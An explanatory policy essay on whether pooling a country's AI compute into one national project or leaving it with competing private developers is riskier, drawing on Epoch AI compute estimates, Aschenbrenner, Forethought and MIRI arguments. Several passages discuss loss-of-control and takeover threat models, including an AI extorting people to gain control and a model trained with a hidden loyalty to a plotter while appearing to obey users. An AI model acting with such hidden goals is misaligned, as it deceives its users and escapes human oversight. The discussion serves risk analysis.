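# Is frontier AI more dangerous when a country's compute is pooled under the state or spread among private companies?

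## Who controls AI compute, and what concentration means

The most capable AI systems are produced by very large calculations on specialised chips. "Compute" refers to those chips, the data centres that house them and the electricity they use. Private companies own most of it. In the United States, which has most of the world's supply, a few competing firms decide what to train with it and when to release the result.

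Some people want the state to take control of a country's compute and put it into a single national project. Others think it is safer to have several private developers competing. Still others think ownership hardly matters, and that the danger depends on whether every developer is bound by the same limit on speed or risk. No country has yet run a pooled project at the frontier of AI, so the evidence has to come from estimates of who holds the chips, formal models, experiments, the conduct of companies and governments, and the record of older state programmes.

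### What compute is and how people count it

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as a single multiplication. A training run is the computation that produces a model or substantially improves one, and its size is the total number of FLOP it takes. Chips are usually compared with the H100, made by the American company Nvidia. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), the H100's rated speed is 1,979 trillion operations per second when it works with 8-bit numbers, which are coarsely rounded. Epoch AI is a research group that tracks the inputs to AI progress and produces many of the public figures on who has how much compute.

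In late 2024, Meta built a cluster of 100,000 H100 chips to train frontier models. At its rated speed, the cluster would perform about 1.5 × 10²⁷ operations (15 followed by 26 zeros) in 90 days. Real training runs achieve only a fraction of that, because chips spend time waiting for data and much of training needs slower, more precise arithmetic.

Outsiders rarely know how much compute a training run used. Bachler (2026), in *AI leaders say they want transparency*, points out that most published figures are indirect estimates, which can be off by a factor of 30 or more. A run estimated at 10²⁶ FLOP could have taken 3 × 10²⁴ or 3 × 10²⁷, so the estimates are little use for ranking close rivals. Chip counts are somewhat more reliable, because chip makers and their biggest customers publish revenues and capital spending.

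Chips differ in speed, so Epoch AI converts them into H100-equivalents. It divides a chip's peak 8-bit speed by the H100's and multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7, for example, is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 by this measure, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit measures theoretical peak speed, but the work a chip actually does depends on the task, so two fleets with the same total may not be equally useful.

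Compute is also only one of two sources of recent progress. The other, Bachler explains, is know-how, meaning better algorithms and better ways of getting performance out of the same hardware. Nobody outside the companies can say how much each has contributed, because the companies don't publish how much compute they used for their latest models. If most of the progress comes from know-how, controlling chips gives less control over AI than chip counts suggest.

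A training run produces a set of model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. Because the weights are a file, copying them is much faster and easier to hide than building a data centre, which takes years. A country could therefore have all its compute in one place and still have copies of its best model end up in several other places.

### Who owns the chips

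"Concentrated" can mean three things. It can mean that few owners hold the chips, in which case it also matters whether those owners are companies or a state. It can mean that few organisations train frontier models. Or it can mean that one decision-maker can order compute moved from its current uses to a single training run. In practice, the organisations that train frontier models are not always the ones that own the chips. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, trains frontier models but owns almost no chips, while Oracle owns many and mainly rents them out.

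Ownership is the best documented of the three. Five American hyperscalers, or very large cloud and internet companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle), held 71% of the AI compute that Epoch AI tracked in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024. Google alone had around 5 million H100-equivalents, mostly in chips it designed itself, which was roughly a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). All Chinese companies together had just over 5%.

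These figures are Epoch AI's estimates. Nvidia tells investors roughly what share of its data-centre revenue comes from the biggest cloud companies, usually about half, and financial analysts have estimated how that half divides up. Epoch AI adjusts the analysts' shares for 2025, using the companies' capital spending as a check, and arrives at about 21% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue for Microsoft, 13% for Meta and 9% each for Amazon and Google. It then adds the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. It runs the model many times, varying the uncertain inputs at random, and reports the median result with a range.

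An earlier Epoch AI newsletter put the five companies' share at about two-thirds, up from about 60%. The exact share depends on the version of the dataset, but the rise is similar in both.

A bigger worry is the age of the ownership data. Emberson finds in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If growth in 2026 stayed close to that pace, more than half of the AI compute that now exists was sold after the ownership snapshot. The shares may have held steady, but there is no way to tell from the snapshot.

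Using customs records, Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, counting the chips China makes itself. These are shares by location, whereas the 5% figure is for ownership at the end of 2025 and leaves out smuggled chips and any computing that Chinese firms rent abroad.

None of these numbers measures state control. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a survey of the largest AI machines, found that companies own most of them and that private industry has outpaced both government and academia. But governments may have more or less control over the chips their companies own. Epoch AI warns that its "China" category covers purchases by companies based in the country and does not mean ownership by the Chinese government. Liu and Turobov (2026) say in *AI supply chain country report* that, for every country they examine,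 neither a firm's headquarters nor the location of its operations is enough to establish government control. Their clearest case is Switzerland, whose firms occupy nine positions in the AI supply chain but carry out only one of those activities in the country. To direct the other eight, the Swiss government would have to deal with plants and offices abroad.

### Who uses them

The companies that own the chips and the companies that train the best models overlap less than one might expect. A frontier developer is an organisation that trains models at or near the highest current capability. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) estimates the total compute that five of the largest frontier developers were using in December 2025 for research, training and inference (running finished models for customers).

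| Developer | H100-equivalents in use (median) | 90% range | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google, its parent |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta, its parent |
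| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | SpaceX, its parent |

Only Google and Meta are among both the five big owners of compute and the five big users. OpenAI, which probably used more compute than anyone else, rented virtually all of it.

Google, the world's largest owner of AI compute, was giving its frontier laboratory, DeepMind, about a third of what it owned at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's model. Google owned about 4.98 million H100-equivalents. About 69% of them, or 3.42 million, were running, since new chips take weeks or months to install. Half of the running chips served Google's cloud business, whose customers include Google's own rivals, and the other half served Google itself, including its advertising and search. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind had the use of 35% of the cloud half, mostly to run its Gemini models for business customers, and 57% of the internal half.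 That comes to 46% of the running chips, or 1.58 million.

The five estimates are not equally reliable. OpenAI disclosed how much power its data centres draw (1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, up from 0.2 two years before), and Epoch AI converted that into a number of chips, 1.74 million. A second method, based on OpenAI's reported spending on cloud services, gives a similar figure of 1.64 million. The estimate for Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, relies mainly on a memo that OpenAI, a competitor, wrote about it for OpenAI's own investors. For Meta, Epoch AI itself calls the split between frontier AI and the systems that choose posts and advertisements "pretty rough and 'vibe-sy'".

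The medians for the five developers add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chip makers had sold around 20 million by the end of 2025 and that about 16 million were running, if installation takes one quarter. The five developers would then have used about 38% of the world's running AI compute. If installation takes two quarters, only about 12 million were running and the share would be near half, though a longer delay would also lower the figures for Google and Meta. OpenAI's share is between 10% and 15%, depending on the same delay. The rest of the world's AI compute was used to recommend videos, run smaller companies' models and serve cloud customers.

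Less than half is still a lot for five organisations, and the share has probably risen since. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, reports that Anthropic spent just under $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026 alone, against $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending has been tripling each year. Epoch AI offers a deliberately naive projection in which the two companies start with 20% of the world's compute between them and grow a third faster than the total. They would double their share in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. This would take an extraordinary amount of money, and Epoch AI doesn't present it as a forecast, but it shows how quickly a modest difference in growth could concentrate the supply of compute.

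### Who can move compute into one run

A company that uses a great deal of compute cannot necessarily put it all into training one model. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its compute in 2025 roughly evenly between research and development and serving customers. At least in 2024, most of the research and development compute went to experiments and only a minority to final training runs. A company could shift more compute to training, but taking chips away from customers would reduce its revenue, and stopping experiments would soon leave it with nothing new to train.

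A developer can't always redirect the compute that runs its models. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its own cloud, on chips amounting to perhaps a quarter of OpenAI's fleet at the high end. The Epoch AI documentation notes that OpenAI probably can't reassign those chips to research. Google's management can move chips between advertising and DeepMind, but DeepMind can't use chips that Google has rented to Anthropic until the contract ends.

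Companies can transfer compute to one another quickly by contract. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay xAI up to $15 billion a year to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of its larger neighbour. xAI, now part of SpaceX, is a direct competitor of Anthropic. The deal matters to the argument about pooling because it moved a large block of compute from one frontier developer to another without a merger or a government order.

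Nobody can currently order OpenAI's rented chips, Google's own chips and Meta's into the same training run. That would require pooling, which means bringing compute from separate owners under one decision-maker by purchase, contract or legal order. A state is the obvious candidate to do this, although it would still have to deal with existing contracts and the customers who hold them. Researchers have tried to calculate how large a run a pooled American effort could manage. China has a programme to link data centres into a national computing network, but helping users find spare capacity falls far short of giving one body the power to command it.

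### Why private ownership is already concentrated

Five companies hold most of the world's AI compute. No government arranged this, and much of it is due to price. AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each and demand exceeds supply, according to Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* (2026). At $30,000 each, for example, a million chips cost $30 billion, not including buildings and power lines. Only a few firms can spend that much year after year, mostly ones that were already making very large profits from something else. This spending now takes up most of the hyperscalers' operating profits, and Epoch AI expects total spending on AI infrastructure to approach $1 trillion in 2026, or almost 1% of world output.

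Designing one's own chips also helps. Google mostly uses its own processors and pays no cloud company's margin on them, so DeepMind probably gets its computing much more cheaply than a laboratory that rents Nvidia chips. Laboratories that rent still have good reason to do so, because they get capacity sooner than they could build it and don't have to find all the money at once. A company can therefore join the frontier without owning a data centre, provided that one of a handful of suppliers will rent to it.

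A downturn could concentrate compute further. Wheeler (2026) warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that a collapse like those that hit the railways would let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. The warning rests on an analogy, which limits its weight as evidence. Still, it describes a route to a single dominant developer that involves no national project. Compute can be private without being spread among many companies, though this debate often treats the two as the same.

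### From private companies to a single national project

Control of AI compute can fall anywhere between state and market, though the choice is usually presented as one or the other. At the market end, companies buy or rent what compute they can afford and decide what to train and when to release it, subject only to the laws that apply to any business. The state may not know how large their training runs are.

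Under licensing, a developer needs official permission before it starts a training run above a certain size, or before it releases the model. The companies still own the chips and still compete. The state gains a veto, which is much weaker than command because the state cannot tell a company what to train instead. Licensing may also unintentionally reduce the number of developers, if only the largest firms can afford to comply.

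"Public-private partnership" is the vaguest of these terms. The state might supply land, electricity, money or protection against spies, and get early access to models or a say in how companies use them. Five rival companies could each have such a deal and keep racing each other. Or the deal could merge them into one consortium with officials on its board, which would effectively be a national project. Because the term covers both arrangements, a reader has to check the contract terms to know which one it refers to.

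In a single national project, the state directs most of a country's frontier compute through one organisation, but it need not own the chips. A government could lease the capacity of every data centre, which would reduce the number of organisations training frontier models to one without changing the ownership figures. Common rules can bind competing companies, and in principle they can also bind a national project if a court, legislature or treaty is strong enough to enforce them.

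### Four kinds of danger

People who disagree about pooling compute often fear different things. Someone who worries most about spies and someone who worries most about a coup can agree on every fact about a national project and still reach opposite conclusions about whether it is dangerous. "Dangerous" therefore has to cover four outcomes, and an arrangement may do well on one and badly on another.

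Loss of control is a failure in which an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend and people cannot stop it. Its likelihood depends partly on how much time and effort developers put into safety before continuing development. Competition can lower that effort (a race to the bottom) or raise it (a race to the top), and which one happens is an empirical question. When a developer hurries, part of the risk it creates falls on everyone else. Economists would call this an externality, and we call it the hazard externality here.

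The weights of a dangerous model can reach the wrong hands through theft, by a thief such as a foreign intelligence service or a criminal group, or because the developer publishes them for anyone to download. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an offline test in which Epoch AI's researchers had GLM 5.3, a model with public weights, attack the Firefox browser through flaws whose fixes had been released but had not yet reached users. The model broke into six recent versions without human help, for about $1,000 each. The researchers could not repeat the result with the Chrome browser. But nobody can recall a model once its weights are public, whoever owned the chips that trained it.

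Seizure of power means that a person or small group uses advanced AI to take or keep power illegally. A head of government, a general or a company's chief executive could do this. The risk depends on who can give the system orders and how many other people would have to cooperate, so the third meaning of concentration, command over the compute, matters more here than who owns the data centre.

Conflict between states here means sabotage, armed attack or war that results from the contest over AI. Its likelihood depends largely on how much time separates the leading country from its nearest rival, and on what the rival believes about that lead. A government that expects to fall permanently behind has a reason to act early. It has to judge the other side's progress from outside, using training-run estimates that may be wrong by a factor of 30.

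## The case for a single national project

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher OpenAI had recently fired, published a long essay called *Situational Awareness*. Its chapter *IV. The Project* is probably the best-known argument that America's frontier AI will end up under state control. The chapter discusses artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at every kind of mental work, and superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond them. Aschenbrenner expects some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. The leading companies would merge "voluntarily" (his quotation marks), Congress would spend trillions on chips and power, and a few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site.

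He doesn't think this has to look like nationalisation. The government might deal with AI companies as the Pentagon deals with Boeing, or it might form a joint venture with them and the big cloud firms.

People want such a project for quite different reasons.

### Winning the race with China

Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of a few months in superintelligence could decide a war, so he wants to combine the West's best scientists and every available chip. He argues that the same lead would help with safety, because a country that is comfortably ahead can take some time to make its systems safe, while rival companies would first have to agree to slow down together.

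He imagines the people in charge having to decide whether to delay a training run by three months when the safety tests are ambiguous and there are intelligence reports that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. He doubts that regulation could cope with such decisions, and wants a chain of command that can make them. He isn't confident that a government project would make them well, but he thinks startups would do worse. Nobody has tested either. His argument also depends on China not speeding up in response.

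Aschenbrenner says his main claim is a prediction that a government project is coming, and that if it is coming anyway, it should start early. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from the research organisation Forethought, accepts that a project that is coming anyway should start early, but disputes the prediction. Rising costs should reduce the number of developers, but not necessarily to one. If AGI brings in more than twice what it costs to train, two projects can split the revenue and both still cover their costs. Governments can also get closely involved through defence contracts without merging the developers. Aschenbrenner expected the mood in Washington to turn sombre around 2026 or 2027, so his forecast hasn't failed yet. The US government's website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* already declares that the country is in a race and intends to win it,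 but the flagship programme it describes is for scientific research and doesn't merge the frontier developers.

The idea got official backing five months after the essay. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made 32 recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). According to MeriTalk, the first was for an AGI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, the secret American effort that built the first atomic bombs. The Washington Times (2024) quotes the Commission as wanting a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI.

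Despite the name, it isn't clear that the Commission wanted a single project. The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* reports that the plan would give long-term contracts and funding to the leading AI companies. That could leave them competing with one another. Axios (2025), which interviewed two of the commissioners, described a bipartisan appetite in Washington for beating China and little appetite for regulating AI. In that climate, a programme would probably win funding by being fast. Someone could accept everything the Commission says about China and still expect its programme to make loss of control more likely.

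The comparison with the bomb also has critics, including Gibbons (2026), who argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. One obvious difference is that in 1941 no companies were selling early versions of the bomb, so the state had no industry to merge. A national AI project would have to take over or bypass several working organisations, and could easily lose time doing it.

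### Taking a weapon out of private hands

Aschenbrenner's other main reason is that if superintelligence is the most powerful weapon there is, a chief executive shouldn't command it any more than one should command the nuclear arsenal. Courts, laws and generals who refuse illegal orders have long restrained the American government's power. The special governance structures of AI companies, he says, collapsed the first time anyone tested them.

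One of his footnotes weakens this argument. He says a company chief attempting a coup wouldn't need the staff to cooperate, because AI would by then be doing most of their work. The same would be true of a president who controlled a national project, and a general's refusal to take part would matter much less if the AI could act without the general.

Spencer Ackerman, an American national security journalist, also wants to take AI from its present owners, but he argues from the left. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), he calls AI a weapon of mass destruction held by a few oligarchs, with other people's jobs, freedom and perhaps lives at stake. He cites an Anthropic researcher who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. He also points out that outsiders can't tell whether the companies are building something that lethal or exaggerating to raise their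 share price. Public ownership would at least let the government inspect their work.

Many readers thought Ackerman was proposing a bailout. In a follow-up, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, he says the owners should get nothing. He calls the issue one of sovereignty and proposes using the Defense Production Act, which lets the president put government orders ahead of private ones. Taking whole companies this way would go far beyond the law's normal use, and the US Constitution requires the government to compensate owners when it takes private property. But priority orders for chips and data-centre time might be enough to pool compute without taking the companies, if the courts allowed orders on that scale.

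Public ownership wouldn't necessarily pool compute. The state could own every frontier developer and leave them all competing. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (July 2026) mocked Republicans for welcoming government stakes in private companies. A minority stake gives the public a share of the profits, but it usually doesn't let officials choose the next training run.

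In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026), Adam Thierer lists safety, security, job protection and wealth-sharing among the usual reasons for state control, which he opposes. Wealth-sharing most clearly doesn't require pooling compute, since the state could tax AI companies or own shares in them. Pooling is more relevant to safety and security.

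### Fewer chances of a catastrophe

Some people who worry mainly about loss of control want a single project because it would mean fewer attempts at something very dangerous. Aaron Scher, of the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made this argument in reply to Forethought. He compares building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn. Some balls are AIs that do what people intend, and others don't. If one bad draw can cause a catastrophe, people should draw as few times as possible.

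Suppose each project has a probability *p* of failing catastrophically, and the failures are independent. One project avoids catastrophe with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* projects all avoid it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance that at least one fails is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Number of projects | *p* = 1% | *p* = 5% | *p* = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 20% |
| 3 | 3% | 14% | 49% |
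| 5 | 5% | 23% | 67% |
| 10 | 10% | 40% | 89% |

These values of *p* are only examples, since nobody has measured the real one. When *p* is small, five projects are almost five times as dangerous as one. When *p* is large, merging them reduces the risk by a smaller proportion, because even a single project is quite likely to fail.

The argument holds even if no one is reckless and everyone agrees about the risk, because five equally careful projects would still create five chances for something to go wrong. This differs from the "unilateralist's curse", in which many people judge separately whether an action is safe and the most optimistic of them goes ahead.

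The case for a single project depends on one failure being enough to cause a catastrophe. Scher thinks it is, because he expects attack to be easier than defence. He argues that people are easy to kill, that an AI might gain control by extorting a small number of them, and that biological weapons seem easier to use than to stop. He doesn't think a safe AI would give much protection if it appeared three months before a dangerous one.

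In the discussion of *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, one of the Forethought researchers answered that one good project might also save the rest, by finding and sharing a reliable way to make AI safe or by producing evidence of danger that the other developers couldn't ignore. The same arithmetic then favours having more projects. If each of five has an independent 40% chance of finding such a method, the chance that at least one succeeds is 92%. Scher replied that companies would have to give valuable secrets to their competitors, and he had seen little sign of that. The Forethought researcher thought the good project would matter more at current ability levels and for the next few years, but that this could easily reverse once AI was superhuman.

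The calculation also changes a lot if the risks are correlated, and they probably are. Frontier developers use similar chips and training methods, and they hire from one another. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that their shared methods have a serious flaw. If the flaw exists, each project has a 50% chance of catastrophe, and if it doesn't, none of them has any. A single project then has a 5% risk, as in the table, but five projects together have a 9.7% risk, compared with 23% if they were independent. If one flaw would make every project fail together, the risk is 5% however many projects there are, and merging them doesn't reduce it.

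There is no reason to think each project's risk, *p*, would stay the same when the number of projects, *n*, changes. If competition raised the risk at each of five companies from 5% to 8%, their combined risk would rise from 23% to 34%. Whether competition does this is a separate question, with its own models and experiments. A merger could also raise *p*, for instance if the new project existed to beat China and its managers felt they couldn't pause. Still, a single project would be more dangerous than five independent ones at 5% each only if its risk exceeded 23%. For the five companies together to be as safe as one project at 5%, each would have to reduce its risk to about 1%. If the failures are independent, this is a strong argument for merging.

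The formula counts projects, but the danger comes from each model a project trains. A single project that trains five generations of models, with an independent 5% risk each time, also runs a 23% risk overall. Scher wants to inspect each system carefully, use the safe ones for safety research, and build another only when there is good reason to expect it to be safe. A single decision-maker could stop without persuading four competitors. The benefit therefore depends on the project's leaders being willing to stop, but the Commission wanted a project dedicated to racing.

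In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) compare a US national project that races for global control with light regulation of private companies. They rate the risk of loss of control as high in both cases. They rate the risk of misuse as low under the national project, because it could keep dangerous models from spreading, and high under light regulation. War and harmful lock-in, such as a permanent authoritarian regime, are both rated high-risk under the national project and medium-risk under light regulation. These ratings are based on the researchers' judgement, not on measurements. Barnett and Scher consider both options unacceptably dangerous and want countries to build the means to halt frontier development together.

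Other people with similar fears want more developers at the frontier. In AI 2040's *Plan A*, Thomas Larsen and five colleagues propose delaying superintelligence until 2040 while making all AI research public and letting dozens of companies catch up. This would raise *n* considerably, so the delay has to keep *p* low.

### Keeping the weights from thieves

Protection against espionage may be the best practical reason for a national project. If China can copy a model's weights, an American lead is worth little, and the American laboratory's safety precautions don't affect what China does with the copy. Aschenbrenner thinks security alone justifies a government project. He argues that a private company probably can't withstand a major intelligence service that has made theft its top priority. The company would need help from American intelligence, strict vetting and constant monitoring of its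 researchers, and physical protection for its data centres.

*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) makes the most detailed case. Harris and Harris wrote it for their firm, Gladstone AI, after a year of work and interviews with more than 100 people, including former special forces operators, intelligence professionals and staff at the top AI companies. They conclude that the Chinese Communist Party has "almost certainly" penetrated every American frontier laboratory. They write that "there is no lead for us to lose" until the laboratories are secure.

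Harris and Harris also say that Beijing may know more about OpenAI's latest work than Washington does, because Chinese agencies spy on American companies and American agencies don't. They think it quite possible that China would wait for an American company to get close to superintelligence, steal what it needed, quietly sabotage the company's remaining work and give the stolen technology to Chinese firms to finish.

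It is hard to tell how much has already been stolen. Insiders told Harris and Harris that foreign states were regularly stealing leading models' weights, but the sources are anonymous and parts of the report are redacted. The public cases they cite include a former Google engineer who took AI trade secrets for Chinese firms, hackers who tried to trick OpenAI employees with fake messages, and the theft of a Microsoft key that gave access to customers' data. These cases show that China tries hard to steal secrets and data and sometimes succeeds, but not that anyone has copied a frontier model's weights. *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (Axios, 2024) reports his prediction that American laboratories would leak key AGI breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. The 24 months ended in June 2026, and outsiders have no good way to check whether he was right.

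A single national project would give a thief one target instead of several. Scher illustrates this with numbers he says are made up. Suppose a thief has a 50% chance of stealing the model from a national project, but only a 33% chance against each of three companies because he has to divide his effort. The chance that at least one company loses its model is then 70%. To be as safe together as the national project, the companies would each have to keep the thief's chance below about 21%. Companies also differ in how much they care about security, and a thief can choose the weakest. This matters most when their models are about equally good. If the company with the weakest security is a year behind, its model may not be worth much to the thief.

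A flaw in a component that everyone buys would also undermine this calculation, and it might defeat the national project as well. Harris and Harris warn that American data centres depend on Chinese-made components, many of which an adversary could use for spying or sabotage. A national project that used today's supply chain would contain the same components, and replacing them would take years no matter who owned the data centres.

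Forethought points out that a single project would also be a more attractive target for theft, and might provoke more serious attacks earlier, before its defences were ready. On any given date, a pooled project might well have a better model than any one company would have had, so stealing it would be worth more. Models of equal ability would be worth about the same to a thief, but the pooled project may reach that level sooner and have less time to prepare.

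A single project might not be a smaller target for spies. Three companies with 100 researchers each have 300 people whom a spy could recruit or blackmail. If the government merged them and hired until it had 1,000, there would be more people to watch. Strict vetting would also make hiring harder, because many researchers at American laboratories are Chinese nationals, and a secret project would probably have to exclude most of them. An earlier essay, *AGI in a vulnerable world*, makes the related point that an organisation can find it harder to recruit talent when it becomes less open.

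The government could instead require the same security of several companies, or provide it for them. Each company would need only enough security to stop the likely thieves, even if the best possible national project would be more secure. A common standard would also address an incentive problem. One former OpenAI researcher told Harris and Harris his guess was that the company's leaders knew security was poor but expected little punishment for it, while spending more on security could make them lose the race. If every competitor had to meet the same standard, none would fall behind for meeting it. Harris and Harris recommend measures that the United States could take now, without a full national project.

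This seems the best answer to the security argument, but it needs inspectors who can tell whether a company meets the standard, and Forethought concedes that auditing might be hard. It also means protecting several sites from the world's best intelligence services, perhaps with too few experts. Forethought thinks a single project's weights would be harder to steal, but that China would try harder to steal them. Pooling would therefore probably do more to stop criminal groups and weaker states than China.

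## The case for several private developers

Merging a country's AI developers leaves fewer places where something can go wrong, but also fewer people outside the project who could notice a problem, object to it or fight back. In a December 2024 analysis for Forethought, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson say they think the loss of those outsiders probably matters more. Their best guess is that centralising Western AGI development would be "net bad" because it would concentrate power, but they are not at all sure of this. Their firmest conclusion is that the answer is very unclear and that nobody should feel confident that centralising would be good.

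### What a merger would remove

Rival developers can watch each other. Their engineers can recognise a suspicious result, and their managers have a commercial reason to publicise it. If the developers merged, those engineers would become colleagues, and exposing malpractice would fall to journalists, academics and officials, who mostly have less expertise or less to gain. Hadshar and Davidson add that the merged project would combine its members' resources, making it more powerful at the same time as it lost its best-informed critics.

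Competition also gives a developer some reason to guarantee that its AI serves the public and doesn't secretly favour the people who built it. This is one form of a race to the top. A monopoly would have much less to gain from such a guarantee.

Competition also encourages wider access to AI. A company with competitors has to sell good models soon and at a reasonable price, or its customers will go elsewhere. A single project could keep its best systems to itself for as long as it liked. Hadshar and Davidson are worried about access to systems much more capable than today's chatbots, because people without them could be almost powerless beside those who had them.

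Competition doesn't guarantee access, though. Adam Thierer writes in his R Street Institute essay that Anthropic considered its Claude Mythos model too powerful for immediate public release. Anthropic held the model back even though it had several strong competitors at the time. Competitors probably shorten such delays, since a company that waits too long loses business to a rival that releases a similar model.

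A merger would also tie the developer more closely to the executive. Hadshar and Davidson expect any frontier developer to work closely with the US government, but the president's time is limited. A single project would get all the attention that five companies would have to share, along with more of the state's other resources. The government and the developer would then be less able to act as a check on each other.

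Hadshar and Davidson don't expect a merger to offset these costs by doing much to prevent loss of control. They think regulation could limit the worst racing between American companies, and that China would respond to a merger by speeding up. They also put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, which they say is lower than many people's estimates. A higher estimate could favour a merger. For example, suppose a merger halved the risk of loss of control but added ten percentage points to the risk of a dictatorship, and the two outcomes were equally bad. Someone who put the risk of loss of control at 8% would oppose the merger because it would reduce that risk by only four points, while someone who put it at 50% would support the merger because it would reduce the risk by 25 points. Hadshar and Davidson say they haven't modelled this trade-off.

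### How a coup would get easier

Aschenbrenner argues that someone plotting a coup with advanced AI wouldn't need the staff to cooperate, and this applies to company chiefs as well as presidents. The outcome would then depend mostly on who controlled the AI and whether anyone else had comparable AI.

The leaders of a single national project could use their most advanced system for months before anyone else in the country had anything close to it, and they would lose no sales by keeping it to themselves. Where several companies compete, a would-be dictator at one of them faces rivals with similar systems, and those rivals' customers might include the army, the courts and the press.

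A plotter could also give a model a secret loyalty by training it to serve one person while it appears to obey its ordinary users. If the armed forces adopted that model, they would be installing a system that serves the plotter. Finding a hidden loyalty takes people who know how to test frontier models. Hadshar and Davidson think a plotter in a single project would probably escape detection more easily, because fewer independent experts would be looking. Some of the remaining experts might report to the plotter.

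Rivals provide protection only while they are close behind. If AI begins to design better AI, the leading company could pull so far ahead that the others no longer matter. Hadshar and Davidson are very concerned about this and suggest ways to prevent it. The government could make the leader sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best, or sell rivals the weights of any model trained with a tenth as much effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) as its best one. The government could also do both. But each sale of weights would create another copy that thieves could target, making theft more likely.

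More developers also means more people in a position to try to seize power. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the leaders of any one developer make an attempt, and that an attempt succeeds half the time when there are no rivals. A single project then carries a 5% risk of a successful takeover. With five independent companies, the chance of at least one attempt is 41%, and rivals would have to cut the success rate of each attempt from 50% to about 10% to keep the overall risk at 5%. Nobody has measured these numbers, and a president might attempt a coup under either arrangement. But the example shows that the case for several developers depends on rivals making a coup several times harder. That seems plausible if the companies are weeks apart, and much less so if one of them is a year ahead.

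Owen Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *AI, centralization, and the One Ring*, objects to a dominant AGI project even if nobody attempts a coup. He compares it to the ring in Tolkien's novels that lets its owner rule everyone else. A project with enough power to take over the world would leave everyone else at its mercy. He thinks there is something wrong with that even if the project treats them well, just as there is something wrong with owning a slave and being kind to him. He thinks persuading people, or getting rich by selling them things they want, is a more legitimate way to gain influence.

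He also theorises that people behave decently partly because they depend on others, who can criticise them or stop cooperating, and that overwhelming power corrupts by removing this pressure. An organisation likely to gain such power would also attract people who want it. A more optimistic view is that rulers are often cruel because they are afraid, and that a ruler with nothing to fear and honest AI advisers might govern well. There has been no such ruler to learn from, and by the time people found out which view was right, they might be unable to do anything about it.

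Cotton-Barratt made the essay deliberately one-sided, and he accepts that a single project could be the best option. He thinks several projects would ease much of his worry, unless they colluded. His argument is moral and relies on a literary analogy. It applies best to a project far ahead of every other in the world. An American project with a Chinese one close behind would be that dominant only within the United States.

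### Shareholders in place of the state

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) proposes leaving AGI to companies whose shares almost anyone in the world can buy. The host government would regulate these companies, and could ban a product or halt development until they met a safety standard. But it would promise not to nationalise them, impose special punitive taxes or force foreign shareholders to sell. Bostrom thinks this is roughly the present situation, so in practice his proposal is largely an argument against nationalisation.

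He trusts property law because it is old and well tested, while any special body for governing AGI would be new. He also likes that companies and governments would each hold some power over the outcome, since a company can decline to build what officials want and officials can forbid it from selling a product.

Bostrom also argues that private companies could be fairer than a state project, although people tend to assume that the state would represent the public better. An American national project would exclude the 95.8% of the world's population who aren't American. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to almost 1, when one person has everything. If Americans shared the project equally and foreigners had no part in it, the coefficient would be 0.96. For worldwide share ownership, he estimates 0.90 to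 0.92. Both are extremely unequal, and his figure for shares is an educated guess, so the gap is too small to be strong evidence for private development. He expects the gap to widen once governments in many countries tax the profits.

The calculation also favours the national project by assuming that every American would have an equal say in it. Bostrom notes that only a handful of congressional leaders knew about the Manhattan Project. Harry Truman, the vice president, didn't know about it until after Franklin Roosevelt died.

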